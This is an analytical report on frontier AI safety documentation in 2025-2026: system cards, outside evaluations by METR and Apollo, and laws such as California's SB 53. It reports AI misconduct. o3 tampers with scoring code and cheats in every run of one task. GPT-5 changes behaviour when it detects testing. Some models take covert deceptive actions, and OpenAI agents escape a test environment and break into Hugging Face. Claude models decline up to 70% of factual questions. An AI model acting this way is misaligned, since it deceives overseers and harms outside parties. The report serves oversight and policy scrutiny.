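Anthropic acknowledges that its system cards and risk reports have much in common, and it now aims to make the risk reports more thorough. It could easily start moving material out of the cards and into the risk reports, and users of a new model might then wait months for that material. Google avoided this delay with Gemini 3 Pro by publishing its separate framework report in the same month as the model.

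So far there is little sign that Anthropic's system cards are losing content. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 still includes results from cyber tests and attacks on the cyber safeguards. It also reports that the models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The regular risk reports concentrate on misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, so cutting the cyber and self-harm results from the card would leave a significant gap in the public documentation.

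The risk reports also overlap less with the system cards than they did. Mowshowitz thought much of the February report added little to the cards, apart from new information on protections and on which threats worried Anthropic most. He found almost all of the August report meaningfully new.

### The four questions for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
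| Was a document available at release? | Yes, a card and the safeguards report | Yes, a card |
| How late was it? | Not late; the sabotage assessment followed after 159 days | Not late |
| What did it contain about dangerous capabilities and methods? | Test results with methods, an alignment assessment, and the protections against weapons misuse | Test results with methods, and 65 pages on alignment |
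| Did what was missing become public elsewhere? | The full argument about sabotage did, in the pilot report, though METR saw evidence that the public did not | An overall risk assessment came only with the February 2026 report |

In 2025, Anthropic added new kinds of evidence to its system cards and also published separate risk reports, so its documentation neither declined nor moved elsewhere. The sabotage assessment, however, came too late for most people choosing a model.

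## Reports by outside evaluators and what they could replace

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it checked an argument the company had already published. Outside evaluators can also test a model themselves and report the results, which might make up for a developer's late or missing report. They did more of this in 2025 than before. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a dated list of its main write-ups, has three from 2024 and nine from 2025 up to 19 November. METR (2025) also released a summary of its advice to OpenAI on the risks of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model.

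The list covers developers unevenly, though. METR worked in partnership with the developer on six of the nine reports from 2025, and all six are about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not take part. METR also evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), but neither model has a full report on the list.

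In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern in the developers' own documents. It counted five pages on outside evaluations in OpenAI's card for o3, two in Anthropic's card for Claude 4 and half a page in Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It listed none for Llama 4 or Grok 3. So some of the models with the weakest documentation also had the least outside testing.

### METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5

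OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 with a full system card, and METR published a report on the model the same day. METR had spent two to three weeks testing how well early versions could work on their own. It found that o3 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, a length METR calls the model's time horizon. METR also found the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work.

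OpenAI included its own summary of METR's report in the card, so readers already had these results. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published 50 days after the release, reported more worrying results that a reader who saw only the 1% average would not have guessed. On one research-engineering task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. When METR presented a task as helping scientists do research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR cautioned that this scenario was somewhat contrived, and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

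In April, METR had to judge o3 by its outputs alone, although detecting a model that hides its abilities probably requires reading its internal reasoning. In a later pilot, OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector on the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's earlier queries and sent METR 25 samples. OpenAI had also given the American and British government institutes early access to o3 for tests that included cyber and biological capabilities. The o3 system card's section on outside assessments has no results from either institute.

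METR got more information about GPT-5. During its three weeks of testing before the August release, it could read the model's reasoning in some tests, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about training and internal evidence. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them significantly about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive without human help. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, with a 95% range from roughly one hour to four and a half. An automated monitor found no clear sign in 789 runs that the model was underperforming on purpose. But when METR's staff read some of the reasoning, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized it was being tested and changed its approach.

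All of this is in OpenAI's GPT-5 card, but OpenAI left METR's examples of cheating and other misaligned behaviour, and the checks on the time-horizon estimate, to METR's own report. According to METR, automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating.

Apollo Research found covert or deceptive actions in about 4% of GPT-5's runs, compared with 8% of o3's. The rate was 28% in an internal version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing. Apollo could not have obtained the 28% figure without OpenAI's cooperation.

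Both models had long cards on the day of release. The outside reports improved documentation that was already good, but did not substitute for missing documentation.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI's joint exercise, published on 27 August 2025, came closer to replacing a missing report because it covered GPT-4.1, which never had a card. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models in June and early July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*.

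OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoids mistakes but limits their usefulness. They followed system messages slightly better than o3 but were generally weaker against jailbreaks. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. For one test, people had written the prompts to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and in one jailbreak scenario the gap between Claude and o3 disappeared after OpenAI allowed for grading errors.

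Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, sabotage and willingness to help with misuse. GPT-4.1 was among the models more willing to help, and this help included detailed instructions for making drugs (Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025)). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic was concerned about misuse of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and that every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

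This was useful new information about GPT-4.1. A reader who had seen only the model's near-perfect score for standard requests on OpenAI's evaluation hub could easily have thought it safer than it was. But Anthropic published its results 135 days after the release of GPT-4.1 and 20 days after the release of GPT-5.

Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, so neither is an ideal judge of the other. Each had a motive to find faults in the other's models, but also to be polite about them, since the other was testing its models at the same time.

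### Who reports on bias, energy and labour?

The largest study of outside evaluation in 2025, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), concerns everyday and social harms. It compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later sources. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 entirely from developers, and 18 from developers that had tested both their own models and other companies'.

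The researchers scored each source's reporting on seven topics from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evaluation of the topic, a 1 meant a vague mention such as "We check for X", a 2 meant concrete results with little explanation of the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the results in context. They adjusted these rules for energy and financial costs, which developers often report as hardware or resource use.

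Developers averaged 0.72 and third parties 2.62. The scores for OpenAI's models show where outsiders helped and where they couldn't:

| Topic | OpenAI's own reports | Outside evaluations | Number of outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 2.8 | 103 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 2.8 | 263 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.18 | 3.0 | 76 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 2.6 | 12 |
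| Privacy | 0.47 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 1.0 | 33 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | None | 0 |

The gap between 0.72 and 2.62 overstates the difference between developers' reports and outside research, because the two were selected and scored differently. A paper on bias in language models enters the sample because it turned up in a search for bias and passed peer review, so it almost certainly contains results and a method. It will score 2 or 3 on bias and lose no points for ignoring energy use. But a developer's release report gets a score on all seven topics, including a zero for each one it omits.

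Reuel and colleagues also give averages that score a topic as zero if it has no outside evaluations. Outside evaluations of OpenAI's models then average 2.10, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI's own reports. This comparison is fairer, but it still sets one company's reports against more than 500 separate evaluations. The researchers scored how much detail a source reported, not whether its tests were sound.

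The study also excluded the severe-risk reports by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute from its scoring, because those reports mostly concern subjects outside its seven topics, such as biosecurity. It therefore can't show whether outside evaluators made up for missing dangerous-capability results. Anthropic is an example of how different the seven topics are from dangerous capabilities. It published the longest system cards of 2025, but its reports average 0.51 in this study, below Google's 1.17 and Meta's 1.18.

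The averages for developers' reports fell and then recovered:

| Quarter of release | Models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 18 | 0.69 |
| April–June 2024 | 15 | 0.56 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.44 |
| October–December 2024 | 19 | 0.53 |
| January–March 2025 | 14 | 0.46 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.28 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 0.66 |

The lowest point falls in the same spring that critics complained about Google, OpenAI and Meta. This timing doesn't deserve much weight, because each quarter has a different mix of developers and the last quarter has only 11 models.

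Comparing each company's scores over time is more informative. Meta scored 3 on bias for Llama 2, 1 for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 1 again for Llama 4. Google scored 3 for Gemini 1.5, 0 for Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and 1 for Gemini 2.5. Both companies reported less about bias than they once had, but most of the drop came before 2025. There were exceptions on other topics, with Llama 4 getting full marks on environmental costs and Gemini 2.5 on privacy.

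The researchers interviewed a few people at companies and nonprofits that develop models, who gave some reasons for the thin reporting. One company employee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid to keep from looking bad. Outside evaluators have no such reason to stay silent about bias, and they can test for it without permission. But they tend to study popular models. Among American models, they studied GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 the most, which is of limited help to someone choosing between the flagship models of 2025.

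### What only the developer knows

Outside evaluators need to be able to use a model to measure its behaviour, capabilities or bias, and they need the company's records for other facts. Reuel and colleagues say that only developers can report with authority on the origin of training data, the labour behind data and content moderation, financial costs, and training infrastructure. Outside estimates of financial cost scored no more than 1 on average for any developer whose results they show, and nobody outside the companies had evaluated moderation labour.

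Even a developer may lack some of these facts if it rents its computers. One nonprofit developer said some computing providers won't disclose the zip codes of their data centres, which makes it hard to work out the environmental effect of the electricity.

The same problem arises with severe risks. METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on several assurances from OpenAI. The company said it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, did not rely on it for critical internal safety work, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR published a summary of these statements but had not independently verified them.

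| Information | What outsiders could find out in 2025 | What they needed from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and capability | How a public model performs in their own tests | Early access, internal reasoning, and versions without refusals |
| Bias and unequal performance | Detailed results for popular models | Little beyond access to the model |
| Training data and methods | Hints from the model's outputs | Where the data came from and what the training rewarded |
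| Computing, energy and cost | Estimates | Amount of computing used, and the location of the data centres |
| Safeguards | Whether particular attacks get through | How the safeguards work, and which users they cover |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | What staff use the model for, and who checks its work |

Outsiders can test a model's safeguards without learning how the company runs them. A tester with ordinary access to Claude could try to get past Anthropic's weapons filters, but could not have discovered that the company had left its blocking classifiers off for contractors. For GPT-5, OpenAI published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report and, with good reason, withheld details that might help attackers. Outsiders can't reconstruct the full report by testing the model.

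### Short tests and approved reports

Evaluators who got access before release usually had little time to test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is a guide rather than a complete record. The table shows some of its entries.

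| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
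| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of severe risks. GPT-5 came closest to this, as METR received its first version of the model four weeks before release.

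METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how quickly testing time can run out. METR received an early version on 4 November and a second on 7 November, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR obtained almost all of its results for the final version after that warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November.

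With so little time, evaluators have to narrow their questions. METR did not assess this model's alignment, persuasive abilities or usefulness for weapons. It also left out most forms of sabotage inside an AI company, partly because a convincing assessment might have required much closer work with OpenAI. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

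Even a longer test just before release would come late for some dangers. METR pointed out in its GPT-5 work that before a model's public release, the company may already be using it internally and a thief could steal the weights. If METR had found a serious risk from internal use or theft, the best time to act would have passed before its testing began.

Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the review would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions afterward. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It does not accept payment for its evaluations,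 but it depends on developers for access.

Government institutes continued to test models in 2026, sometimes in even less time. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week. Both had tested Opus 4.5 the previous November. Governments can therefore learn something about a model before its release, but the public benefits only if the institute or the developer publishes the findings.

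METR's access has improved considerably. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, though OpenAI still had to approve the write-up (METR, 2026). METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists another partnership report, from September, on Claude Opus 5.5.

The bigger change came with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarized the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. Ordinary users could not have established this because they never see the models and working practices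 it depends on. Outsiders can therefore report on internal use, but only if the companies give them access. In 2025, most of what METR knew about internal use came from written assurances.

### How much came back

Outside evaluators supplied only a small part of the safety information missing in 2025. They added most to the public record on o3 and GPT-5, which already had full system cards. Anthropic's tests of GPT-4.1 gave the public important evidence on misuse, but more than four months after the model's release. METR measured how well Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 could work autonomously, but its results did not explain Google's testing for weapons risks or xAI's filters. Academic researchers covered bias and harmful content well, but mostly for older models. None of these reports supplied the dangerous-capability results that OpenAI left out for GPT-4.1, Meta for Llama 4 and xAI for Grok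 3.

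## Documents required by or filed with governments

Developers might also have sent the missing test results to governments, but in the spring of 2025 almost no law required them to write a safety report on a new model, whether for the public or for officials. The main legal requirements took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. Some require companies to publish documents, and others require them to send documents to officials, who keep them confidential.

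### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, was the first of these channels to produce documents. Developers voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) came out on 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1. It does not include that model's missing risk rating, since its questions are about the company's general practice. OpenAI wrote that it tests for chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy risks before deployment. For examples of outside testing, it cited two 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1, and referred readers to their system cards for details. It answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks.

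The Hiroshima reports help readers compare company policies, but a report that relies on system cards for its evidence can't replace them.

### Model reports for the European Union

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly its term for frontier models. Developers can meet these rules by following the Code of Practice of July 2025. A developer that signs the Code must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model, describing the risks it assessed and the protections it chose. The Code asks developers to publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material from it.

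These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the start date and had a full public card anyway.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company combines its public and official reporting. OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a model report and publishes "details" in system cards. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It promises to publish changes to the framework within 30 days but makes no such promise about updated model reports, so European officials could have a newer assessment than the one in the public system card.

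The framework is itself a public summary of another document, OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI left out.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 did the most to require public reports. At first it covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, announced added transparency rules in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* on 9 July 2025, the day xAI presented Grok 4. He said the rules would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. California enacted the bill on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026.

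California's SB 53, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which make such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an older one. The White House and Seoul commitments set no such deadline. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card counts as this report if it contains the same information.

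SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law therefore does not require developers to publish results on bias, invented facts or sycophancy, which made up much of the older system cards and OpenAI's evaluation hub.

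Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services two other kinds of document, which are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, due every three months by default. The second is a report of any "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovering it. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The law doesn't require any public report on the internal-use summaries.

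California's legislature wrote that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold a company's overall conclusion about internal risk. Anthropic publishes its own overall conclusion in its risk reports.

The enacted law gives readers of the public documents some legal protection. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. When companies redact a published document, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law does not require audits of the reports. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

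### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York enacted its RAISE Act in late 2025 and amended it in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the privacy association IAPP, found that the amendment closely aligned the act with SB 53, though New York gives companies less time to report incidents. Illinois followed in mid-2026. According to the consultancy KPMG, its law adds annual independent audits of whether large developers comply, a requirement that California dropped.

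The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards are ready. These deadlines do not determine whether the public will see the auditors' findings.

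| Channel | Who writes what | Who receives it | What the public sees | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process | Volunteers answer questions about company practice | OECD | The answers | OpenAI's report: 15 April 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories report on each covered model | EU AI Office | A summary, in some cases | In effect 2 August 2025; enforceable a year later |
| SB 53: public documents | Large developers write a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Anyone, through the company's website | Both, with redactions | January 2026 |
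| SB 53: internal use | Large developers summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | January 2026 |
| SB 53: incidents | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised report | January 2026; public reports from January 2027 |
| New York | Developers write documents much like California's | The public and the state | Safety protocols | Enacted late 2025; amended March 2026 |
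| Illinois | Developers write similar documents and undergo yearly audits | The public and the state | Safety protocols and risk assessments | Enacted mid-2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies hire outside auditors | Not settled by the deadlines | Not settled by the deadlines | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

### The 2025 releases under California's rules

Government filings explain very little of the public safety documentation missing in 2025, because the laws that require them came too late. California's SB 53 may have influenced what companies published in the last weeks of the year. Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and xAI published its own on 31 December. But SB 53 can't be the whole reason that reporting improved, because OpenAI had already published a card the day it released GPT-5 in August, and Google had done the same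 for Gemini 3 Pro in November.

The law would have affected the 2025 releases differently, assuming that the models were above the computing threshold and their makers counted as large developers:

- **Deep Research.** Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use. There is no exception for an expensive subscription, so OpenAI would have owed a report on 2 February, 23 days before it published one.
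- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** The law has no exception for previews as such. It does exempt models that a company shares mainly in order to develop or evaluate them. Google would have struggled to claim this exemption for a model it had opened to all its free users.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI's argument that this was "not a frontier model" would have depended on how much computing went into training it. Its performance relative to o3 would have been irrelevant. OpenAI has not published the computing figure, so outsiders could not have settled the question.
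- **Grok 4.** xAI would have needed a report on 9 July.
- **Llama 4.** SB 53 requires a summary of results but sets no minimum level of detail, so Meta could at least have argued that its single page on severe risks was enough.

The law is therefore much better at preventing late reports than thin ones, though even its timing requirements are open to dispute. Meta's full report on Muse Spark is dated 20 days after the model's launch in April 2026, which would be lawful if Meta had published the required summaries on launch day.

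Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think raised a different problem, which Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay on the findings of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

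If it was a new frontier model, users had it for seven days without its card. If it was only an upgrade, Google had to publish a report only if the change was substantial. SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

The same law could apply to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google gave it first to selected network defenders, who are third parties, so even this limited release can count as deployment.

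### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Public reports also let outsiders check whether a company follows its own rules. The Midas Project first did this under SB 53 in February 2026, days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

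OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones. The company said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

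In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. It has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any of the four categories for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

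OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had rated both models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The governance framework partly supports OpenAI. It doesn't explicitly promise to publish tiers, and OpenAI writes that it uses them "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for manipulation. For cyber and biological risks, readers probably lose little from the missing labels, because the tiers resemble the Preparedness levels. Tier 2 for biological weapons, for instance, means that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, which is very close to OpenAI's definition of High. Astra's published Critical rating for cybersecurity similarly suggests Tier 3.

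The omission of loss of control is harder to justify. OpenAI defines three tiers for this risk, and one criterion for Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that read its reasoning. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which is one part of the risk, but according to the Midas Project it has no assessment specifically for loss of control. The Astra card describes the model as extremely capable at cyberattacks but does not include OpenAI's rating of its ability to escape oversight.

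SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it carries out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish a summary, though not necessarily a tier number. If it did not carry out that assessment, it may have failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could still argue that relevant tests elsewhere in its cards are enough, and no court has ruled on the question.

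### Are the binding frameworks strong enough?

The dispute also shows a weakness in requiring companies to follow rules they write themselves. In the governance framework, OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law. The document it has named for SB 53 is therefore not necessarily its most demanding one.

Gallagher finds a clearer split at Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy is detailed but voluntary. The company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which defines risk tiers but does not attach binding protections to them. An auditor could find that Anthropic had followed the framework without learning whether it had kept the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

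Most frameworks were weak from the start. Papadatos (2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, not how carefully each company tests its models. They suggest that a company can promise rather little and still comply fully with its framework.

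There is still a serious argument for flexible rules. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength because nobody yet knows which standards would be best. She agrees that legislators should not write the technical tests, but wants independent bodies to write them under government supervision, as happens in financial accounting. That would address thin reports like Llama 4's better than a publication deadline does.

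*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also favours a flexible law under which companies design their own safety practices and governments check their claims. It says that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort the information it receives about incidents, and it calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation. Some contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but have some stake in how the state implements the law.

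### Enforcement so far

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. There is no sign that anyone has had to pay one yet.

The state has, however, sued OpenAI over a related matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), an announcement by the attorney general's office, says the office was investigating the incident and monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November.

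According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, profits, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. California may have relied on these older laws partly because they let a judge order such changes, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. The suit may still affect safety reporting, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

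OpenAI responded that every major AI lab faces the same problem. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of its agents in tests but had made only 27 public. If the figures are right and count the same kind of event, officials knew of about three times as many incidents as the public did. Officials learned the larger number through an investigation, and a lawsuit made it public.

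SB 53 might not have revealed those incidents. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer was not deliberately testing for such deception. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, lasted roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, but it did not obviously meet either definition.

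OpenAI has since asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had opposed the original bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Carnegie report also says that California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. But unless the state also changes the confidentiality rules, most of what companies add to those reports will reach officials and not the public.

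## What counts across developers show about the amount of information

The record so far differs from company to company, but a count across companies could reveal a general trend. The best-known count appears to show a steep decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale, and the average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Four of the researchers announced the result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article on the website of Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

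The headline is accurate about the average score, but it is much weaker evidence about safety documents. Most of the index covers other subjects, and most of the fall in the average score comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored.

### How the Transparency Index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company that publishes excellent tests of weapons risks but keeps its data and computing secret can therefore score poorly.

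The researchers scored each company on a single flagship model, generally as of May 2025. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that runs the index, lists Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Grok 3 among these models. GPT-4.1's missing card therefore didn't lower OpenAI's score, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro came out too late to be scored.

Two researchers independently scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89% of them. They then sent each company its scores and invited corrections, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. The index therefore partly measures how much work a company puts into responding.

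### Where the 17 points went

The researchers wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, reworked 36 and left only nine unchanged. Many changes made points harder to get. In 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. A few changes made points easier to get. For example, a company that doesn't know how much energy its cloud provider used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the provider.

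The set of companies changed as well. Fourteen companies took part in 2024, and only nine of them appear in the 2025 edition. Separating the two groups shows how much of the fall happened within companies:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 in 2025, including four newcomers | 41 |

The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 points and lowered the overall average by more than eight points. The five companies that left had scored better than those that stayed, and their departure lowered it by about three more. The nine companies in both editions lost only about six points on average, roughly a third of the fall in the overall average.

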